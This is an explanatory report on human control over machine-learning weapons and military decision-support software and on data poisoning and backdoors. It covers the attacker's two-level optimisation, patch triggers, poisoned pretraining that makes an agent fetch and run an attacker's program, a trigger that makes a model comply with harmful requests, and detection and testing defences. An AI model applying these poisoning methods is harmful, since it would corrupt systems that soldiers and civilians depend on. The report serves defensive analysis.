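# Human control over machine-learning weapons and military command systems: corrupted data and fast fielding

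## What the systems do and what human control means

Armed forces use machine learning, a way of making software by training it on examples, to find targets in video and radio signals, to rank those targets, to plan operations and, in some weapons, to choose what to hit. Many of these systems only advise an analyst or officer, who decides what to do. Others can carry out an attack after launch with no further human input. In both cases a person is responsible for the strike, and their control over the system depends on whether they can foresee what it will do, notice when it goes wrong and stop it in time. Wrong or corrupted data can weaken all three abilities, and so can rushing systems into service.

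### One strike, from sensor to impact

Military writers call this sequence the kill chain. Outlook India (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry describes it as finding and tracking a target, choosing a means of attack, and then assessing the result. It is easier to see where software is used if the chain is divided into six steps: detect, identify, nominate, approve, attack and assess.

Suppose a brigade suspects that a rocket launcher is hiding along a tree line. A reconnaissance drone films the area, and a model marks a patch that does not look like vegetation (detect). A model, perhaps the same one, gives the patch a category and a score, such as "rocket launcher, 0.91" (identify). The score reflects how well the patch fits patterns in the training data, the examples the model learned from. It is not necessarily the probability that a launcher is there, though it is easily read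 that way. Other software merges the sighting with intercepted signals and earlier reports, ranks it against other candidates, and may propose a gun or a drone to strike it (nominate). An officer looks at the entry and says yes or no (approve). A munition flies toward the vehicle, and if jamming cuts its radio link, a model on board can keep it locked on (attack). Afterwards a drone films the spot again, and a model compares the new pictures with the old ones (assess).

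A learned model can affect every step, including approval. A person still gives the approval, but by then software has sorted and scored the candidates. Errors also carry over from one step to the next. If the model mistook a farm truck for a launcher, the approving officer sees a launcher on a list, and an assessment model trained on the same pictures may well report afterwards that a launcher was destroyed.

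Real systems cover different parts of this chain. Israel's military says its data-processing tools help analysts cross-reference information, while human analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described interceptor drones that can guide themselves to an incoming attack drone and engage it after an operator selects the target and gives the command. Both accounts are the militaries' own descriptions of their practice, as reported in Outlook India's survey.

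### Advice, autonomy and the loop

Israel's tools, on that description, are decision-support systems: software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who formally decides whether to approve each one. With an autonomous weapon system, a person approves only the activation, and the weapon then selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body most closely associated with the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets" without further human intervention after activation. Their sensors detect heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares the readings with a target profile that somebody set in advance.

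The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The directive took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. The definition, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator supervises, so a weapon still counts as autonomous when a person is watching it on a screen. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 text referred to a "human operator" and that the new one dropped "human". The directive defines an operator as a person, so the change is smaller than it might seem.

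In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 2026 to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline fell in early September, but whether a new text has taken effect is unconfirmed, so this report uses the 2023 wording.

The directive also has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 essay in Just Security, describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now hunt for single tanks across the area, it is unclear whether an operator has still "selected" them. The directive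 gives examples of a specific target group, such as a particular flotilla of ships, but does not specify how tightly bounded a group must be.

Much of the public debate uses different terms. A person "in the loop" must act before the weapon attacks, one "on the loop" watches and can step in, and one "out of the loop" can do nothing after activation. These are not agreed legal categories, and two people in the same role can have very different amounts of control. An officer with an hour, live video and a second source of intelligence is in the loop, but so is an officer with ten seconds and a list of targets. A supervisor on the loop whose radio link has failed can no longer step in, and so is in practice out of the loop.

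The operator's role can also change while the hardware stays the same. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. According to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that in practice the operator makes the final decision on each target, which would put a person in the loop. If that is right, the drone remains semi-autonomous because of a restriction that is partly procedural, and a military can relax a procedure far more quickly than it can build a new weapon.

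Bloomberg reporters reviewed a revision of US military targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not release. Their report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, says the new chapter on the future envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate actions in current systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The two statements are compatible because the chapter concerns future systems and the official was describing current practice. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, although Pentagon officials and foreign leaders often cite such a requirement.

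Planning software fits these categories even less well. Just Security says it is unclear where the directive would place what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step actions alongside staff officers. These agents could influence every option a commander sees, even if no weapon were autonomous.

### Rules that people write and rules that come from examples

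Autonomy does not require machine learning. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, and according to Just Security, it arguably met the Pentagon's current definition of an autonomous weapon. Using machine learning does not make a weapon autonomous either, and the two properties cause different problems for the people in charge.

Older air defences, such as the American Patriot, classify radar tracks largely by hand-written rules. A simplified rule might treat an object as a ballistic missile if it is falling faster than a set speed, at more than a set angle, and gives no friendly identification signal. A rule may be a bad one, and hundreds of rules can combine in ways their writers never thought of. But when such a system misclassifies an aircraft, an engineer with the recorded track can replay it, find the condition that the track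 satisfied, ask why somebody set the threshold there, and change the rule.

Nobody can write a comparable rule for what a propane tank looks like from above, in every light and from every angle. So engineers collect images, x₁ to xₙ, and people attach a label to each, y₁ to yₙ. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them and written together as θ, to make the average error over the examples as small as it can:

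minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's output for image i, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label. The program can learn to recognize a propane tank only from which pictures carry that label, because the expression contains no description of one. If every tank in the collection stands on concrete, the model may come to respond partly to concrete, because doing so lowers the average error.

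An engineering specification is a statement of what a product must do. For a learned recogniser, the training data is a large part of that specification. Engineers directly set the list of categories, the penalty for errors and the score above which the weapon acts, but the boundary between "tank" and "not tank" comes from the labelled examples. Someone who changes enough of the labels therefore changes the weapon's behaviour without changing its code, and a review of the code alone would miss that part of the specification.

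Engineers can inspect a learned system's training examples, repeat the training, read every number in the model and test it on new pictures. They generally cannot identify which numbers represent "propane tank", or list in advance every scene that will trigger that label. Kramer (2026) explains in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that rules derived from patterns in data let a system handle situations nobody anticipated, but for the same reason no one can fully predict what it might do. A hand-written rule may be predictable but useless for recognizing a camouflaged vehicle.

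### Judgment, control and three tests

Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many supporters of new international rules prefer "meaningful human control". Neither phrase has an agreed definition. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the American wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates.

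There is a good case for that flexibility. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and requiring an operator to approve each interception would add delay but very little thought. A commander who launches a weapon into an area of sea she knows has no civilian vessels may exercise more judgment than a pilot watching a broken video feed just before impact. People who authorise and operate the weapons must still follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. In its 2023 summary of the policy, the U.S. Department of Defense also expects a weapon to have performed reliably under realistic conditions. Kramer reports that some experts even argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because a munition that can examine its target before striking is safer than a bomb or shell that cannot.

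The argument for "control" starts from the fact that conditions on the battlefield can change after a person makes a judgment. A person may activate a weapon on the basis of a general target profile without knowing which object it will attack, or when. Before it strikes, civilians may walk into the area or a soldier may surrender. The ICRC is particularly concerned about weapons whose behaviour people cannot readily predict or whose effects they cannot effectively limit. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those designed to target people.

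The two camps disagree about whether a decision before launch can replace the power to intervene afterwards. Sometimes it can, but how often depends on how well the people launching the weapon can predict its behavior. For a learned model, that depends on its training data and the conditions it was tested in. People who rely on a bad prediction are still exercising judgment, but their judgment doesn't protect anyone.

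Neither phrase helps much in checking whether a particular crew controlled a particular system. A more usable standard starts from the ways a person can affect a strike. Before activation, people can choose whether to use the system, where and with what settings, and they choose well only if they can **foresee** what it will do. After activation, they can only intervene, which requires enough information to **notice** that something is wrong and a working means to **stop** the system in time. The Pentagon says the directive aims to reduce both the probability and the consequences of failures. Foresight mainly reduces the probability, while noticing and stopping limit the consequences.

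When a system does poorly on one test, the others matter more. A weapon that nobody can recall after launch may still be under control if its target signature is narrow, the area is small and the flight is short, because foresight can then provide nearly all of the control. Decision-support software, by contrast, is easy to stop because the officer need only reject its recommendation, so control depends almost entirely on whether the officer can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one.

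### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, and one of them killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Seven weeks later, Kramer reported in *The New York Times* that no pilot had guided the drone that killed them, citing Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

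On their account, people programmed the drone, a small fixed-wing model called the Molniya, to fly to that particular petrol station. Close to the station, the software was to pick the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. Before it got that far, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. On this evidence, the software did not select the three people who died. They died because people had sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, and because nobody was in a position to correct its approach when it went wrong.

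Meduza (2026), in *NYT*, lists the evidence investigators used to infer from debris that the drones were autonomous. The drones carried cameras but no antennas, and none of the half-dozen in the group was transmitting. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, commercial minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. The module was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could see stored terrain images, and they say they could tell which kinds of target the drone's makers had trained it to attack.

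Some of these clues prove more than others. A missing antenna rules out a pilot on a radio link, but Kramer notes that earlier drones also flew on fibre-optic cables or to preprogrammed coordinates, and neither kind needs an antenna. Terrain images show that the drone could navigate by landmarks, but navigation alone does not make a weapon autonomous. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, but this does not establish what they did. The target categories in the code distinguish a drone that chooses its target from one that only navigates, but Ukrainian officials are the only source for that reading of the code. Reporters saw and photographed the modules of two other drones that had failed to explode. As Meduza points out, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Russia has not publicly confirmed any of these findings.

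Claims about autonomous Russian weapons call for caution because some have gone beyond the evidence before. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) recalls that Western experts questioned in February 2024 how automated the Lancet-3 drone was and whether it could reliably recognise objects. The evidence on the Molniya is stronger, because several physical signs agree and the investigators had software to examine. Russia is probably testing self-targeting drones of this type. The report that the fatal drone was one of them is credible, but outsiders have not been able to check it.

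It was probably not the first deadly use of such a weapon either. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told Kramer only that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an earlier report, also unconfirmed, that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024.

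The definitions also allow this strike to be classified in two ways, depending on what counts as the target. If the target was a propane tank, the software was meant to select it, so the weapon was autonomous. If the target was the petrol station, operators selected it and the software only refined the aim point, which is close to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category.

Under the three tests, any control the operators had depended on what they could foresee at launch, because without a radio link they could neither notice the failing approach nor stop it. They knew the destination and the kind of object the drone would look for. How well they could predict the rest depended partly on training that took place in virtual reality, according to Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute. The city's defenders have now propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to make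 them look unlike the tanks in the training data.

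## How tampering with training data changes a model

The plastic sheeting around Zaporizhzhia's propane tanks changes what a drone's camera captures in flight, but not the drone's model. Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data to change what a model learns, and it happens earlier and elsewhere. People can also put errors into a dataset by accident, for example by mislabelling a picture, but an attacker can choose errors that matter in battle and barely affect test results. The people who later launch the weapon then predict its behavior from a good record that an enemy has arranged.

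### What the attacker wants, can touch and knows

An army that expects to face machine-guided drones might want the enemy's software to miss its rocket launchers or mark the enemy's own trucks as targets, or it might only want enemy commanders to stop trusting the software. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, adds less obvious possibilities in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025): a reconnaissance model that misreads terrain, or logistics software that lowers the priority of critical supplies.

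Public data is the easiest for an attacker to reach. Developers scrape text and pictures from the open web, so an attacker only has to publish something where a later collection will pick it up. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) stresses that this may not require breaking into a classified system.

Armed forces depend on the same sources. Many developers start from a pretrained model, which somebody else has trained on a large general collection, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of their own examples. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, write that open datasets and pretrained models are coming into military use because building recognisers without them is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. The supplier of the pretrained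 model is therefore a possible attacker, as are the people who collect and label examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that outside contractors often gather fine-tuning data and that an adversary could infiltrate them, though researchers have paid less attention to how feasible that is.

An attacker may be able to influence a model's training data without touching any files, because a military that trains on footage of enemy equipment can only use what the enemy leaves in view. If the enemy keeps its launchers under the same netting whenever a reconnaissance drone is overhead, the model may learn to recognize the netting rather than the launchers, even though every label in the dataset is correct.

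The attackers in the experiments below also differ in what they know. Some know nothing about the model's design or how its owner will train it, while others run the training themselves, so a 95% success rate means something very different in the two cases.

### General damage, chosen errors and backdoors

The crudest poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on all kinds of input. If an attacker swaps enough labels at random, the recogniser will confuse tanks with trucks, and the first serious trial will probably show it. The buyer loses time and money but is unlikely to field the model.

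A more selective attacker tries to cause errors only on chosen inputs. For example, the model might classify one type of launcher as a civilian lorry and get everything else right. If launchers are rare in the test set, average accuracy barely changes. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that this attack would succeed in a military setting, because testers would notice a recogniser that fails completely on one class. They are probably right where testers score every class separately, but an error confined to one variant of launcher, or to launchers in snow, would be harder to spot.

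A backdoor is learned behavior that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. For example, a model may recognise a launcher in every trial and continue to do so until the enemy paints a certain pattern on its roof, so the attacker decides when the model fails.

Researchers have demonstrated several versions of this attack on object detectors, programs that find the objects in a picture, draw a box around each and name it. A survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), describes triggers that make the detector miss objects or report ones that do not exist. In *DETOUR* (2026), one attack makes the detector label every object in the picture a "person". The trigger in *ShrinkBox* (2025) only makes the box around an object smaller, but this made a driver-assistance system's distance estimates more than three times worse.

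### The two-level formula

Poisoning puts a second optimisation on top of the ordinary training that sets a model's internal numbers, θ. Write D for the defender's clean examples and Δ for the attacker's changes to them. The attacker's problem is then:

choose Δ from B to maximise: G( θ*(Δ) )

where θ*(Δ) is the θ that minimises: (1/m) Σⱼ ℓ( f_θ(xⱼ), yⱼ ), over the m examples in D after the changes Δ

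B is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as 250 web pages or the labels that pass through one contractor. G measures how useful the finished model is to the attacker. The lower line is normal training. The defender carries it out in good faith on the altered examples, and reducing error on them trains the attacker's intended behavior into the model.

For a backdoor, G has two parts:

G(θ) = P[ f_θ(x with trigger) = attacker's answer ] − λ × (accuracy lost on ordinary inputs)

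The first part is the chance that the trigger works. The second part penalizes visible damage, since a model that does badly in trials may never enter service. λ sets how heavily that damage counts.

In this formula, an attacker with poor access has a small B, and one who doesn't know the defender's data or methods has to guess the lower line. Solving it exactly would mean repeating the defender's whole training run for every candidate Δ, which is infeasible for a large model, so attackers approximate. The approximation can fail when the defender trains in a way they did not expect. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attack whose success rate fell from 99% to zero when the model's new owner retrained the whole network instead of only part of it.

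### Why ordinary accuracy can stay high

If a clean model and a poisoned one give identical answers on every picture without the trigger, their accuracy on a test set can differ by at most the share of test pictures that contain the trigger. A backdoor whose trigger appears in one test picture in 10,000 can lower accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, and the two models score the same if the trigger appears in none.

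Training can produce such a model because the lower line of the formula rewards it. The average error is smallest when the model matches the given labels on both the ordinary and the altered examples, and the trigger reliably distinguishes the two. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the basic design in 2017 under the name BadNets. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker marks some training images with a small patch and gives them a false label. The model learns its normal task and also learns to associate the patch with the false label.

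Even very simple models can be given a backdoor with little loss of accuracy on clean images. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares backdoors with plain label swapping on two small standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. In every condition tested, the backdoor worked on 97% to 100% of triggered images. Accuracy on clean images changed by at most 1.2 percentage points for the digits. For the clothing, the largest loss was 3.3 points, when a fifth of the training data was poisoned.

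These pictures are easy to classify, and the experimenters controlled everything about them. The result shows that a model can score highly on tests and still have a backdoor. It does not show how hard it is to plant one in a system that somebody else is building, and figures for that vary widely.

### Poisoned text: 250 documents and what they did

According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that an attacker could potentially manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, the word fragments that language models read. That would taint about 0.27% of Dolma, a representative dataset for training such models. Researchers at the time measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which seemed to protect the largest models because even 0.1% of an enormous dataset is a lot of text to plant.

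Souly and colleagues tested that assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers in θ). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. No backdoor succeeded with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size acquired one, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the number needed stays roughly constant, larger datasets give an attacker more places to hide the same number of poisoned documents.

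The trigger in those 72 models made them produce gibberish rather than give false advice or carry out an order. In smaller experiments by the same team, one trigger switched a model's output from English to German, and another, planted during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the clean fine-tuning data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable product.

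A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the initial training text of three models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, and then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The assumed attacker could add documents to the public text but knew nothing about the model's design or later training. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, a trigger made of a company name in an ordinary file path led the largest agent to issue a command that fetches and runs the attacker's program on 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure fell to 10.5%. The poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of ordinary prompts, and their general ability matched that of clean models.

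For both success rates, a prompt counts as a success if any one of 32 attempts produces the command. This measure suits an attacker who gets many chances, but it would overstate the danger where a trigger appears only once.

Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data, or roughly half a million documents. When they cut this to 2,500 documents, about as much poisoned text in total as Souly and colleagues' 250 longer ones, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Together, the two studies show that a few hundred documents can plant a crude disruption, but a specific harmful action that survives later training has so far taken many more. At the same share of poison, success rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. When the researchers wrote the poisoned documents in a different style,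 the 92.7% fell to 3.2%.

### Poisoned pictures: vehicles and aerial scenes

Liezenga and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to a military recogniser. Few pictures of military equipment are public, so they built their own set of 1,456 images in three categories: civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They put a small patch on a share of the training images, relabelled the objects in them as military trucks, and fine-tuned two common detectors. For each share of poisoned images, the table gives the attacker's best result and the model's F1 score on clean images in the same run. The F1 score accounts for both missed objects and false reports.

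| Detector | Training images poisoned | Highest success rate | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5 |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1 |

These results would discourage an attacker. Poisoning a fifth of the data produced a one-in-ten success rate, and the settings that worked half the time did damage that any competent tester would notice. Even those rates overstate the attack's success, because the poisoned models also labeled objects in clean pictures "military truck", often as frequently as when the patch was present. Much of the apparent backdoor was therefore general damage from so many false labels.

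The finding that attacks on text models need only a constant number of poisoned samples does not help the attacker here, because 250 images would be about 17% of this small set, close to the level at which the attack mostly failed. As Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge, the set is too small and too easy to represent a real program. The same attack did better in its original publication, with success rates of 48.5% and 75.7% on two larger collections of everyday photographs.

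Dunnett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about civilian pictures. One existing attack that alters only data made objects disappear 29% of the time in one detector and 98% of the time in another, so an attacker who does not know which detector the defender uses has little idea how well the attack will work. They also found that earlier studies had overstated attacks' success. In one attack, the detector reported the false label for more than 99% of marked objects, but it also reported the correct label for 45% to 76% of them, depending on the detector, so an analyst would have seen both a wrong box and a right one for those objects.

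Their own attack made the detectors miss objects at least 97% of the time, but it requires a much more powerful attacker, one who controls the training process. That is a real possibility when a military hands training to an outside company. Two of the detectors lost only about one point of ordinary performance. The third lost six, which might have raised questions.

*ShrinkBox* is the main counterevidence. Its box-shrinking trigger worked 96.4% of the time with a negligible change in normal performance. This may be partly because the attacker aimed for less, since the detector still found the object and named it correctly. The result is still a reason not to treat the TNO numbers as a general limit on what altered data can do to a detector.

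In the newest work on aerial imagery, Jin and colleagues tampered with shared pretrained vision models so that the backdoor lay dormant until a new owner fine-tuned them on clean data. One test used overhead pictures of 45 kinds of scene, and the trigger was meant to make the model label any of them a "parking lot". The trigger almost never worked before fine-tuning but worked 87% of the time afterwards, while the model labelled 93% of ordinary pictures correctly. The attacker had not seen or altered any of the owner's data. When the owner used a different collection of aerial pictures from the one the attacker had prepared with, the trigger still changed the answer for 87% of scenes in one type of model, and for 49% and 40% in two others.

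The attacker did have to foresee what the owner would use the model for. In a test on pictures of digits, the attack's success rate fell from 45% to almost nothing when the owner trained on a different kind of digit image. The aerial test also covered only sorting whole scenes into categories, not finding a vehicle within a scene.

### Does this reach a closed military pipeline?

In a closed pipeline, cleared staff collect the images, label them and train the model on guarded machines. This shuts out outsiders who post documents on the web, at least from the final stage of training. It also denies them the chance to experiment. Liezenga and colleagues found no clear pattern in which patch sizes worked, and they doubt that an outsider could do the necessary trial and error unnoticed. People can also inspect 1,456 images one by one, which is impossible with a web-scale collection.

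The trigger is a further obstacle for an attacker. Jin and colleagues use a faint pattern across the whole image, which someone must add after the camera takes the picture. Liezenga and colleagues consider that unrealistic for a guarded military system, and an enemy who could edit a drone's video feed would have simpler ways to mislead the drone. A patch on a tank's roof doesn't require access to the feed, but it has to work at different distances, at odd angles and through dust. Dunnett and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained with digitally added triggers responded poorly to physical ones, and they tested their own attack on photographs of real objects.

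There is also a serious case on the other side, because few pipelines are closed from beginning to end. Most start with a model or dataset from outside. Jin and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both found that clean training at the end does not reliably remove what came in at the beginning, and in the aerial test the clean training activated the backdoor. An insider with a security clearance bypasses the safeguards altogether, and the enemy still decides what the sensors see.

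Tampering with the shared starting model seems the most plausible attack, because it requires no access to secret data and one tampered model could reach many different programs. But none of the experiments has yet combined a tampered starting model, a guarded military dataset and a physical trigger in a test of vehicle detection from the air. The threat is credible enough to justify tracing where starting models come from, though nobody can yet quantify how likely such an attack is to succeed. A later section covers whether testers could find such a backdoor before fielding.

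### Poisoning as a covert weapon

In an essay for the Lieber Institute that gives his personal views, Conti proposes that the United States poison its rivals' military AI. He would treat this as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. The poisoning could begin in peacetime, before the enemy's system reaches a battlefield. He compares it to the sabotage of ciphers in the Second World War, and he thinks the most effective and riskiest way to carry it out would be through a compromised engineer inside the enemy's program.

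His strongest argument is that an attacker alters only a few examples, while the defender must check everything. Hershkovitz, writing from the defender's side, agrees that attackers can often cause harm with few resources, while detecting and repairing it takes many. Even without any fighting, suspicion alone might help the attacker, because an army that no longer trusts its targeting software may go back to slower human decisions.

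Conti himself raises several objections. China and Russia are working on defences, and they could also corrupt the training data of the United States, which is particularly exposed because it relies on open, commercial and foreign-derived data. An enemy might keep using a corrupted system that still destroyed things, and might blame Washington when the system killed civilians. The practice could also erode trust in AI everywhere. Conti answers that national security and the lives of service members justify the practice under careful oversight, with triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations.

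The evidence on triggers makes that last assurance hard to accept. In the TNO test, the poisoned models wrongly labelled pictures that had no trigger as military trucks, and one of the other two categories was civilian cars. An attacker who makes a targeting model fail has some influence over what it misses but much less over what it hits instead. Conti himself rejects the claim that poisoning would "ensure misidentification" and says only that it may make it more likely.

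Poisoning can spread harm more widely than a decoy, though a defender of his position could reply that armies have always used decoys and camouflage to make an enemy misidentify things, and that poisoning merely does so earlier. A decoy stays in one place and draws fire onto itself, whereas a poisoned model can make errors wherever the enemy uses it, including over cities, and the attacker cannot call it back. Poison in a public dataset spreads further, since hospitals, allies and the attacker's own contractors may train on the same files. Poisoning also undermines human control, because it is meant to stop the enemy commander from foreseeing what his weapon will do. Civilians near his target depend partly on that foresight for their safety.

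### Has anyone poisoned a weapon in service?

None of these works reports a publicly confirmed case of data poisoning in a weapon in service. Hershkovitz's April 2026 study presents four prominent real-world examples of data poisoning, none involving a weapon. In 2016, users of Microsoft's Tay chatbot quickly changed its behavior. The Wikipedia and LAION cases of 2023 concerned collections that developers scrape to train language and image models. The Russian-linked Pravda network placed manipulated material in open sources, where models may absorb it in training or look it up during use. The fourth example is a 2018 study in which researchers misdirected a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. Hershkovitz calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", which is fair for chatbots and public datasets, but the public evidence on weapons in service still consists of laboratory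 tests and arguments.

That record would probably look much the same if a few attempts had succeeded. A military that found a backdoor in its own drones would have good reason to keep it secret, and a drone that ignored a marked vehicle would look like one that had simply failed to recognise it. Conti expects poisoning by an insider to be nearly impossible to attribute. The lack of public reports could also mean that the attack is as difficult as the TNO results suggest, and no public evidence so far shows which explanation is right.

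## What testing and monitoring can find

An army that buys a targeting model may worry about a planted backdoor or accidental labeling errors. To check for either, it will probably start as it would with a new radio, by trying the model many times and counting the failures. This is the core of test and evaluation, the trials and analysis a military uses to judge whether a system works, before and after it enters service.

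### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose testers show a recogniser 3,000 pictures and it gets every one right. Call its true failure rate p. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible after a clean run, statisticians usually set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 3,000 trials the bound is 0.1%, so a model that fails once in 1,000 pictures has one chance in 20 of getting through all 3,000 without an error. If units then use that model 5,000 times, it will make five errors on average. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 trials without an error.

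The bound is useful because testers can calculate it without knowing how the model works. But the trials must be independent, and frames from the same video may not be. If the 3,000 pictures are frames from 30 flights, the frames from each flight share the same weather and often the same vehicles. In the worst case, they count as only 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%.

The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. If 2,970 of the pictures show summer fields and 30 show snow, the bound for snow alone is 3/30, or 10%. If half the pictures in a winter campaign show snow, the overall failure rate could be about 5%, which is 250 errors in 5,000 uses instead of five. Trials with no snow pictures would put no limit on the failure rate in snow. Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in, does the most harm when the trials also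 leave out the new conditions.

An enemy who has planted a backdoor controls when the trigger appears, so a system that does well in trials without the trigger could still fail every time it appears in use. Testers are unlikely to guess the trigger, because a patch of ten by ten squares, each black or white, has about 10³⁰ possible patterns. Their odds are somewhat better than that number suggests, because a near match can also set off a backdoor (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*). *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research program on finding and removing backdoors.

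### Records and filters

The earliest defence is to record who collected each training example, with which sensor, who labelled it and who has changed it since. A digital fingerprint, a short number computed from a file's contents, exposes later tampering because changing a single pixel changes the fingerprint. If a labelling contractor is found to be compromised, the army can use the records to find every example the contractor handled and every model trained on them.

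Records cannot show whether an example was trustworthy to begin with. They would show no tampering with a false label that a bribed contractor entered on the first day, or with real footage of a scene the enemy staged. Reese and colleagues also think it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and outside models it builds on, but they still recommend careful data sourcing and checks on where models come from. The model checks are probably more useful to a military, because an attacker can tamper with a starting model without access to secret data.

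Filtering, which means examining the data itself and discarding whatever looks wrong, should catch crude poisoning. But Reese and colleagues describe an attack called Poison Frogs in which no single training picture looks suspicious. They also describe a study in which simple anomaly checks failed to stop poisoning of the human preference data used to shape a language model's answers.

Filters can also screen live inputs. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested existing security tools on prompts that contained triggers. A gibberish detector caught 70% of the prompts in which a Greek letter replaced the identical-looking Latin "o", but only 4% to 6% of those in which the trigger was an ordinary word such as "freedom" or "cool". Tools designed to detect hidden instructions caught almost nothing.

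A purpose-built filter can do much better. In TrojAI, the research institute SRI trained a network to recognise and correct the internal signals that a triggered picture produces in a street-sign classifier. The attack's success rate fell to 7%, and the backdoored classifiers scored 96% on ordinary pictures. The network needed 288 classifiers for training, half of them with known backdoors, and used 300 reference pictures. A military would have to build a similar collection for its own kind of recogniser.

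### Scanning a finished model

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI program in 2020. The program mostly addressed the case of a buyer who receives a finished model and cannot see its training data. Evaluators at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other institutions made collections of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted scanners to detect backdoors in models the teams had not seen.

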